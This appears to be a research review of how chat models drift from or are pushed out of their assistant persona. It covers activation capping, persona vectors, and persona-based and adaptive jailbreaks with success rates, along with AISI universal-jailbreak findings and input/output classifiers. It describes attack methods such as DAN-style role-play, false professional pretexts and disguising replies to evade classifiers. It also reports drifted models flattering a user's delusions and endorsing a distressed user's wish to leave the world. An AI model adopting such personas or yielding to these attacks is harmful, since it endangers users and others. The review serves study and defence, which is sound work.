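Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the assistant persona without being asked. They had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI, with 100 conversations per topic for each pairing of tested model and simulated user.

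All three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding conversations. They mostly did in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three moved well away from the assistant, whichever model played the user. Llama moved furthest when the subject was AI and subjective experience. Models tended to be far from the assistant end when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded descriptions of what their existence feels like, or disclosed emotional distress. They tended to stay close to it for practical requests, such as one for a checklist.

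The team then tried to predict the model's position on the axis using only a numerical summary of the meaning of the user's latest message. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since its previous reply (R² of 0.10).

It is tempting to read the low figure as a sign that the past has a strong hold on the model, but a model with no memory of its earlier position could produce it too. Suppose, for illustration, that the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position and the rest is noise. Successive messages in a conversation tend to be alike, so suppose also that their effects correlate at 0.5. Then

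R² for change = 0.65 × (1 − 0.5)² ÷ [2 × 0.65 × (1 − 0.5) + 2 × 0.35] ≈ 0.12.

That is close to what the team found. In these conversations, the model may mostly have been following the user, with each new message resetting its position, which is somewhat different from a persona that wears away turn by turn. The team cautions that the history still matters indirectly, because the user's message depends on everything said before it.

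Fifteen turns is also short. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on coding sessions with thousands of steps, reports the opposite result for coding, which looked like the safest subject in the fifteen-turn conversations.

In one of the team's case studies, the opening message told Qwen to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Qwen's projection onto the assistant axis dropped at once, and dropped again when the user asked about the character's background. Requests for ordinary explanations raised it, and after enough of them it returned to the assistant's usual range. Qwen then refused a question about obtaining a fake passport in half of the runs, whereas it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. These models refuse harmful questions much more often when the conversation contains no jailbreak, so some of the broker's influence evidently remained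 without showing up in the projection.

A larger experiment found a similar pattern. The team gave the model a role in the first turn, measured its position relative to the assistant, and asked a harmful question in the second turn. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Across 2,750 first turns, distance from the assistant correlated with harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The choice of role explained much of the rest. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

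### Setting a floor under the projection

Constant steering towards the assistant risks making a model less capable, since it alters every token whether or not anything has gone wrong. Lu and colleagues instead proposed *activation capping*, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose *v* has length one and τ = 5. If the projection is 2, then 2 − 5 = −3, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3*v* adds 3*v*, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, then 7 − 5 = 2, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. Constant steering with a strength of 3 would also raise the 2 to 5, but it would raise the 7 to 10. Despite its name, the rule sets a floor on the projection, and it doesn't change the part of *h* perpendicular to the axis.

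The team tested capping on Qwen and Llama. They found that it had to act on several layers at once, and chose eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the network. They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections across 912,000 responses, which they say is close to the default assistant's average. A floor near that average would also affect a fair number of normal replies, so it was not obvious in advance that the models would keep their abilities.

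The models kept their capabilities, at least on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%, with no explanation for the difference. The team chose the best setting using these same evaluations, so the results might be slightly weaker on new ones.

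A reduction of 60% still leaves many jailbreaks working. A success rate of 65.3% before capping would fall to about 26%, and a rate of 88.5% would fall to about 35%. Both are far above the rate for questions without a persona. Holding the model at its usual position on the axis therefore recovers only part of its usual behavior, perhaps because a single linear direction cannot capture the whole assistant persona. The researchers doubt that it can, and think some of the persona may be in the weights without being visible in the activations.

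Capping did better in their case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening, and Qwen stopped hedging and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen kept hedging and Llama recognised the distress. The case studies are a few selected conversations with simulated users, so they are better evidence of what capping can do than of how often it works.

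### How loose is the tether?

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards a region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it". The jailbreak results are the strongest support for this. A single system prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from under 5% to well over half in chat models trained to decline harmful requests. Strikingly, the models also drifted when users talked about their troubles, which is a normal use of a chatbot.

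However, a lower projection does not necessarily mean that the assistant persona has been displaced. Some of the drift could be the default assistant adjusting its tone, since replies to someone in distress are bound to be warmer and more personal than replies about a spreadsheet, and the roles at the far end of the axis tend to be expressive. In the worst conversations, the text leaves little doubt that something had gone wrong, but the averages do not distinguish displacement from a change in tone.

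The word "tethers" fits the results fairly well, since ordinary requests pulled Qwen back towards the assistant. "Loosely" is harder to assess because it implies a comparison, and the study has nothing to compare with. Its steering and drift tests on chat models cover a single release from each maker, and the team steered Llama 3.1 70B only in its base version. Differences between Gemma, Qwen and Llama could come from their makers' training data, their size or their post-training, so comparing them by release date would reveal nothing about a trend. The three models were also well behind the leading commercial models, and the team ran them without the extended reasoning that is now common. The phrase describes a few open models from 2024 and 2025, and it may or may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

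### Persona vectors

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its default but gives little information about what it has become. *Persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure one trait at a time. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. A researcher writes one prompt that brings out a trait, such as evil, and one that suppresses it. The model responds under both, and a judge model discards responses that are incoherent or don't show what they should. The persona vector is the difference between the two average activations:

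*v* = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite.

Researchers can add a trait's vector to a model's activations to strengthen that trait, or track the model's projection onto the vector during further training to catch unwanted changes in character. An angel persona and a demon persona might have similar projections onto the Assistant Axis, but they should be easy to tell apart on a vector for evil.

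Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the method to study when traits form in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. Because a base model can't follow an instruction to be evil, they described a malicious man called Alex and had the model continue a story about him, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's wallet. A usable vector for evil existed after 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, but they still worked on the finished chat model.

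They then applied the same vectors after each stage of post-training. Training on supervised examples weakened only the impoliteness vector's effect. The evil and sycophancy vectors had less effect after the next stage, when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little further difference.

This is the closest available evidence to a before-and-after test, although it compares training stages of one model, not successive models. The directions remain after post-training, which counts against the dominance reading, and steering of the same strength has less effect afterwards, as expected under the firmer-selection reading. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly write that post-training "only tunes its volume".

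The evidence is limited. When the team repeated the work on Apertus-8B, another open model, vectors for evil from the earlier part of pre-training had almost no effect on the chat version, so whether a trait survives may depend on the model. The effects are also modest, as the best method tested for extracting the evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100. And because a trait is only a small part of a character, a network could keep a direction for cruelty but lose the ability to play a convincing villain through a long scene.

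*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to compare a chat model's default replies with the personas it plays on request and with characters in stories it writes. The work began with a small Gemma model, and a replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results. At the three layers examined in Llama, the assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with the role-played personas, but only 0, 2 and 4 with the story characters. Steering the features for the assistant's traits changed the role-played personas but not the story characters.

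If this holds for larger models, a persona that a chat model plays on request is still partly the assistant, and the network can separately represent characters with almost none of the assistant in them. The 275 roles in the Assistant Axis study were all personas played on request. Steering along that axis may therefore miss some of the characters that differ most from the assistant, and a model could become much harder to move between roles while remaining just as able to write a murderer in a novel.

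### Comparing one release with the next

No published study seems to have measured the Assistant Axis across successive releases of one model family and reported how hard each was to steer. The closest evidence is in the appendix to Lu and colleagues' paper. The default assistant lies at one end of the first component in Llama 3.3 70B but not in the earlier Llama 3.1 70B, where the component doesn't clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest. Later post-training may have set the assistant further apart from other characters. But Lu and colleagues mention this difference only to explain their choice of method, and they don't report how much steering each chat model could withstand.

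The models needed for a proper comparison exist. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, lists three Gemma generations of similar size, released in June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026. It also lists Qwen3-32B from April 2025 and Qwen3.5-27B from February 2026. Researchers could extract the axis separately for each release and measure how strongly they must steer the model away from the assistant before half of its replies lose the assistant's identity.

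Researchers would also need to read the replies. In an invented example, an older model's default lies at 6 on the axis and the model takes on another character when its projection falls below 4, so a push of 2 is enough. A newer model might need a push of 4, either because its default has moved to 8 or because its threshold has dropped to 2. Either change would point to firmer selection if the other characters were as vivid as before. It would point to dominance if they were faint, or if the replies became nonsense at steering strengths the older model tolerated.

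The choice of language would matter too. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 down to 0.378. In languages with less training text, the model's default state was further from the helpful end of the axis. Steering against a language's own axis also increased the success of persona-based jailbreaks more than steering against the English axis did. Across a family of models, the assistant persona could therefore appear steadily harder to displace in English while changing little in other languages. The results also suggest that the persona's stability varies by language within a single model, perhaps with the amount of training text in each language.

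Steering requires access to the network, so outsiders depend on what developers disclose about the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes steering experiments. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of its alignment chapter, Anthropic used them to investigate reckless behavior during autonomous tasks. Steering with persona vectors for rigor, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Vectors for pleasant emotions, such as feeling relaxed, had the opposite effect. Persona vectors evidently still influence a frontier model of 2026. But a more cautious Claude is still the default assistant, and the summary includes no comparison with an earlier Claude, so the finding has little bearing on whether the persona has become harder to displace.

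Developers may also begin to steer the models they sell. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 that names steering vectors among several hidden methods for limiting the model's help with building frontier AI. The plan had nothing to do with persona, and Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours of a hostile public reaction. But the same technique could hold a model near its default character, much as capping did for Qwen and Llama. A persona held in place this way would resist displacement in every test an outsider could run through the chat window, even if the model's weights were the same as those of a model that gave way.

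## Role-play prompts and persona-based jailbreaks since 2022

Most people who try to move a chat model out of its default character have only text to work with, since they can't steer its activations. The simplest approach is to ask the model to be someone else. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing prompts that told it to act as a different AI without rules. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. When old prompts stopped working, people posted new wordings.

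Researchers have since found ways to measure persona jailbreaks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) lists DAN as an older technique. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares attacks and defences, treats persona attacks as a separate class, alongside attacks that disguise a request or dictate the style of the answer.

### The first measurements

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could produce persona attacks in bulk. They listed 43 categories of harmful output that providers block, and GPT-4 wrote one question for each. For each category, GPT-4 then invented five characters who would probably give a harmful answer and wrote three prompts per character. Each target model answered three times under each prompt, giving 45 replies per category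 and 1,935 per model. The team also asked each question 20 times with no persona.

| Model | Harmful replies, no persona | Harmful replies, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The team also used GPT-4 to judge the replies. On 300 replies that humans had labeled, it missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher. The team left out the optional moderation filters, so these figures are for the trained models alone.

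Some of the questions were innocuous, such as one that asked only how someone might spread their perspective widely. A default assistant can answer that with harmless advice, but here the harm came from the outlook of the character, a propagandist. The attacks succeeded especially often at getting the models to promote xenophobia (96.30% across the three models), disinformation campaigns (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%), where much of the harm lies in the attitude of the reply. The study is better evidence of displacement than most jailbreak results because the replies took on the character's values as well as its voice.

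Vicuna was the smallest of the three models and the least vulnerable. It may have been worse at staying in character, although the team didn't test this. A low success rate can therefore result from poor role-play ability as well as from a default persona that is hard to displace.

Shah and colleagues estimated that a successful attack took one to four hours by hand, or 10 to 30 minutes with a model's help. The fully automated version took seconds but worked less well. Lu and colleagues' persona jailbreaks, taken from this dataset, succeeded more often on newer open models. Because the two studies used different judges and prompt selections, the higher rates don't show that models became easier to displace, though they also show no progress in open models.

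### Fewer refusals, little more harm

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, started with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films. They used an automated search to generate variations and keep the ones that drew the fewest refusals. They then tested the best persona prompt for each target model on 520 harmful requests, both alone and combined with an attack that rewords each request persuasively.

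| Attack | Refused | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| Persona | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Persuasion | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Persona and persuasion | 0.8% | 71.2% |

The persona removed almost all refusals, but harmful replies hardly increased. GPT-4o mostly stayed in character and avoided the harmful part of the request. GPT-4o-mini did the same, and its refusals fell from 98.7% to 1.3% while its harmful replies rose from 4.8% to 5.0%. The persona would therefore seem to have displaced the assistant completely if a tester counted only refusals, but to have had no effect if the tester counted only harmful replies.

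Adding the persona to the persuasion attack raised the rate of harmful replies by about 17 percentage points, so it did weaken the model's resistance somewhat. The search rewarded personas for avoiding refusals but not for harmful content, so it may have favoured characters who are merely too agreeable to refuse. A search that rewarded harmful content might have found characters who displaced more of the assistant.

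The persona that Zhang and colleagues developed on GPT-4o-mini reduced refusals from 99.6% to 24.6% on Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 99.6% to 87.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Playing a character and becoming one

GPT-4o mostly played a character under Zhang's personas, while GPT-4 often became the character under Shah's. A model *plays* a character when the assistant's values still limit what its reply may do to the user or anyone else, and *becomes* the character when the character's values take over. A new voice or name doesn't show which has happened, since a model speaking as a pirate may still decline to help with a poison.

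*RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models stick to assigned roles, includes a scenario that separates the assistant's voice from its concern for the player quite well. The model plays the antagonist in a game. It has to stay menacing and never admit that it is in a game, but it must de-escalate immediately if the player gives a genuine safety signal. It must also avoid threats or hatred that mirror real attacks on people's identities. The model can fail by lapsing into the voice of a helpful assistant or by ignoring the player's signal.

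A refusal to play a villain is weak evidence for the dominance reading because it comes before the model has tried to write the villain, so it shows very little about what the network could have written. Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2 that training a model to refuse can leave its ability to continue the text almost unchanged. The model may also refuse because its developer trained it to turn down such roles, or because the assistant finds the request distasteful.

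A model that plays a villain convincingly but still refuses dangerous requests is more informative. The convincing performance shows that training hasn't erased the character. The villain would have no scruples about answering, so something other than the villain's values must be causing the refusal. If an older release played the villain equally well but gave dangerous answers in character, then the newer release would have the same range, but the assistant's values would be harder to displace, as the firmer-selection reading predicts.

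Trained refusals could produce the same result on dangerous subjects, so the test should also use limits that refusal training doesn't cover. For example, a user could interrupt a scene in which the model plays a swindler to ask about a real purchase. If the model is only playing the role, it should answer honestly.

*Split Personality Training* gives another reason to think that a jailbreak can change one character and leave others intact. The method gives a model a second, honest persona that reviews the main model's answers. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the reviewer never approved a harmful answer. But an automated tool that attacked the reviewer directly succeeded after four attempts on average.

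### Are newer models better at villains?

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested 18 model versions on 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. These ran from heroes such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene to continue. A judge model then deducted points for anything out of character, and they calculated

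score = 5 − 0.5 × *D* − 0.1 × *M* + 0.15 × *T*

where *D* is the total deduction, *M* is the largest single deduction and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. Average scores fell from 3.21 for heroes to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

The villain scores allow a rough comparison between successive releases.

| Family | Earlier release | Later release |
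|---|---|---|
| GLM | GLM-4.5: 2.55 | GLM-4.6: 2.96 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 2.41 | V3.1: 2.71 |
| Claude | Opus 4.1: 2.48 | Sonnet 4.5: 2.56 |

The later model did better in all three pairs, which counts against a steadily narrowing range. But the differences are small for this scoring method. Three extra turns without a new mistake add 0.45 to a score, which is more than the gain from GLM-4.5 to GLM-4.6. The Claude pair also compares models from different tiers.

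Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' weak portrayals of villains. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had two master manipulators shout insults when they were supposed to outwit each other. Deceitful and hypocritical villains drew some of the largest point deductions, as one might expect if models have learned to be honest. However, loyal villains drew a larger average deduction than cruel ones (3.74 against 3.33), and safety training wouldn't obviously discourage loyalty. This may be noise, since only 23 of the villains were loyal, or complicated villains may be hard to write. The ranking includes no base models, so it can't show how well the ranked models wrote villains before post-training.

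*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) comes closer to testing the cause. It trained Llama-3-8B on role-play data in which the villains' share of the dialogue ranged from zero to half. As that share rose, the model became better at role-play and scored worse on safety. In this small model, learning to play villains weakened the limits, so playing a villain was not cleanly separate from becoming one.

The best evidence for firmer selection would be a newer model that plays villains better than its predecessor and also has stronger limits. Nobody seems to have published both measurements for the same pair of releases. Yi's ranking also ends in autumn 2025, before the Claude 5 and GPT-6 models.

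### Old prompts flatter new models

Developers can train on jailbreak prompts once they are public. A new model may then recognise and refuse every prompt in an old test but still comply when the same idea is reworded. For this reason, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected exact copies of public prompts to do poorly, and they rebuilt the underlying methods in new words.

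A fixed test can also be unfair to older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 can be expected to score lower. To check that Astra could resist more than the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

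An *adaptive* attacker changes its approach according to how the target responds. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests the same open models against both fixed templates and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the success rate of each kind of attack.

| Model | Fixed templates | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
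| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 88% |

GPT-OSS-20B looks six times as resistant as Gemma when tested with the templates, but that advantage disappears against the adaptive attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar result for added defences. MetaSecAlign, for example, allowed only 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark but gave essentially no protection against adaptive ones. The paper concludes that fixed tests alone are not enough to consider a defence robust.

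Which of two model generations appears more resistant can depend on the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes two attacks that transfer between models. With repeated tries, one succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 and 100% to Llama 3, while the other succeeded on 97% for Llama 2 and 30% for Llama 3. Neither attack relies on a persona, but a trend measured with only one persona attack could likewise reverse under a different one.

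Adaptive tests can be hard to compare across models because the attacker can differ from one target to the next. *GUARD* (2025) uses role-playing language models to write jailbreaks, and by default the attacker is the same model as the target. It reports success rates of 77.2% on GPT-4 and 68.2% on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have been jailbroken more often partly because it faced a more capable attacker.

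### The newest GPT and Claude models

Published tests of the newest models mostly mix persona attacks with other kinds. The most detailed independent test of Claude is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). He ran automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a reply as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. OpenAI's figures come from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

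| Measure | Earlier models | Later models | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play (Franco) | Opus 4.8: 0.17% | Fable 5: 0.04% | Same test |
| Harmful replies to one-shot persuasion, including role-play (Franco) | Opus 4.8: 3.00% | Fable 5: 0.42%; Fable 5.1: 7.63% | Different attacker model for Fable 5.1 |
| Harmful replies to adaptive search (Franco) | Opus 4.8: 8.52% | Fable 5: 5.02%; Fable 5.1: 8.75% | Different attacker and in-loop scorer for Fable 5.1 |
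| Cyber jailbreaks refused (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59% | GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% | Same kind of test; new robustness training for Astra |
| Safe replies on violent wrongdoing (OpenAI) | GPT-5.1: 95.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 93.4% | Same test, outer safeguards off; difficult conversations rather than jailbreaks |
| Safe replies on hate (OpenAI) | GPT-5.1: 80.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 98.2% | Same as above |
| Methods that worked on over 75% of requests in a domain, out of 1,500 tried (Timm and colleagues) | Opus 4.8: 0; GPT-5.5: 0 | Fable 5: 0; GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 | Developers' safeguards on; lower reasoning setting in the first screening of the later models |

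The GPT figures show no general improvement in model-level safety between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. Replies improved on hate, changed little on violent wrongdoing, and got worse on gore. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6's main advance in robustness was in the system around the model, including new classifiers that read its activations. For Astra, the company put more work into the model itself. Astra's result on cyber jailbreaks therefore reflects a change in the weights, but it still fits the outer-defence reading, because that reading counts trained refusals as an outer defence. OpenAI set out to protect against cyber misuse in particular, and the figure does not measure how Astra handles a harmless persona.

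OpenAI also tested Astra against adaptive attackers that it had not used in training, over several turns and with production safeguards off. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget, which is a demanding standard. If attempts are independent, a model with a 99% chance of withstanding each one has about a 90% chance of withstanding all of 10 (0.99^10) and a 37% chance of withstanding all of 100 (0.99^100). OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. This is stronger evidence of a real improvement than a score on old prompts, although OpenAI designed and ran the test.

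Fable 5.1, the newest of the Claude models, gave harmful replies to persuasion far more often than Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 and has not rerun Fable 5 with it, so he trusts the direction of the difference more than its size. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 43.9% of the persuasion and search attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Excluding empty replies, adaptive search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both, 9.7% and 10.1%, so Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 in adaptive search came mostly from answering less often. Franco treats the empty replies as refusals, but a filter around the model could also produce them.

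Persona prompts still contribute to successful attacks on some flagship models. Timm and colleagues included them among the components they combined. An expert's 500 combinations yielded 385 methods that worked on over 75% of requests in at least one domain for Grok 4.5, and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-made methods that worked for biological weapons fell from ten to zero, while the numbers for the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. A firmer default character should have helped in every domain, so protection aimed specifically at biological weapons is the more likely explanation.

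Many of the attacks that still work on Claude don't ask it to adopt another persona. In the successful cases that Franco prints, the attacker gave the request a respectable purpose, such as authorised security testing or advice for parents, and the model accepted it. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in a very small test. Claude Opus 4.6 gave way in two of five conversations, both times on the first message, after the attacker claimed to be doing graduate research in one and network testing in the other. In these cases the attacker misrepresents who is asking, and the model is still acting as the assistant when it helps someone it takes to be a professional, so a more stable assistant persona wouldn't necessarily stop such attacks.

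## Universal jailbreaks and the safeguards around the model

Someone attacking a commercial chat model usually has to get past both the model's training and the safeguards around it, and a failed attempt doesn't show which one stopped it. This matters for the best-known evidence that jailbreaking has become harder, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release.

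### Ten minutes and seven hours

In May 2024 the AI Security Institute found that every model it had tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes significant progress since then, at least for some systems. It compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got answers about biological misuse from the older system and over 7 hours to find one for the newer system, roughly 40 times as long.

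The institute uses "universal jailbreak" to mean a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests. In these tests, the answers also had to be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Universality matters because making a weapon takes many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

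With enough effort, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so training had not removed these models' ability to give forbidden answers. This is evidence against the dominance reading where compliance is concerned. It is weaker evidence about character, because a jailbroken model may still be the default assistant, acting on false information about who is asking.

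The fortyfold increase is also less precise than it looks. The expert broke the older system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the newer system. The ten minutes therefore partly reflect which attacks were public at the time, and anyone who already had the new attack might break the newer system just as quickly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Xander Davies (2025) calls attack time a pretty rough metric. He expects attackers to become more sophisticated as defences improve, so attack times could stay level while defences get better.

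Differences between systems, or between subjects within one system, are nearly as large as the improvement over those six months. The figures below come from the report and the talk.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
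| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder still to protect. An attacker can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer cannot patch copies that other people already have. According to the written summary published with Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed systems. In the talk, he gives no number and says only that there has been much less progress.

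The contrast between Claude and Grok in tests by Timm and colleagues shows that the gap between companies persisted into 2026. The researchers estimated that an automated random search would cost about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The AI Security Institute tested whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak, as people had hoped they would be because they would understand what the attacker was doing. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies described the trend as positive but slight, and attributed the much larger gains to companies' targeted investment in separate classifiers or extra training. The assistant's character evidently doesn't become much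 better protection against misuse just because the model is smarter. Deliberate character training could still help, but this comparison doesn't measure it.

### Newer results from the institute

As of late 2026, the institute does not appear to have published a second Trends Report or an updated series of attack times. The separate results available are mostly about hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, probably GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

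According to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's system card, the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. In February 2026, the institute had also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

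The six hours that a cyber jailbreak took in 2026 could be a large improvement if hacking was among the "other" harms that took ten minutes in 2025. Davies didn't say which harms those were, so the comparison is only suggestive. Comparisons may become easier because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a common framework for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

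### How input and output classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic placed two classifiers around the model, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and estimates whether it is harmful. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless conversations.

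To train the classifiers, the team wrote a list of permitted and restricted content. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document of the same name that describes Claude's character. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests and replies for each category, which the team translated, reworded and disguised to add variety. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the classifiers.

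These classifiers target content, such as instructions for making a weapon, regardless of which character the model is playing. They can therefore stop a persona-based jailbreak even when it has completely displaced the assistant, provided the reply falls within a restricted category. But a classifier for chemical weapons won't stop a user from talking the model into being a cruel companion or a conspiracy theorist.

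The team first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 took part. Participants tried many methods, including role-play and DAN-style prompts. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted an attack that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a usable product.

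One submission seemed to succeed because a bug let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply. An attack on a complete system can therefore succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the model or the quality of the classifier.

The team then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks about chemical weapons. They used only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training, so the results give a rough estimate of how much each layer contributed. Refusal training in the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attacks. Adding the classifiers blocked at least another 81% of the attacks, so fewer than 5% succeeded. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

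Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers on prompts from the earlier human attacks.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first two rows, in which refusal training seems to do almost nothing, probably understate its effect. The attackers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, which is probably why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers. Refusal training works much better against plain requests, as the very low rates without a persona in the role-play studies suggest. The table is good evidence that the classifiers were the main obstacle for attackers who had already found a way round the refusals.

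### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the next version, also from Anthropic. Attackers had learned to disguise replies so that they looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't read the prompt, so the team built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and reply together. This was more robust but used about 50% more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

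In the final system the first stage is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the model's own activations:

probability of harm = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the activations, *W* and *b* are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

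In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

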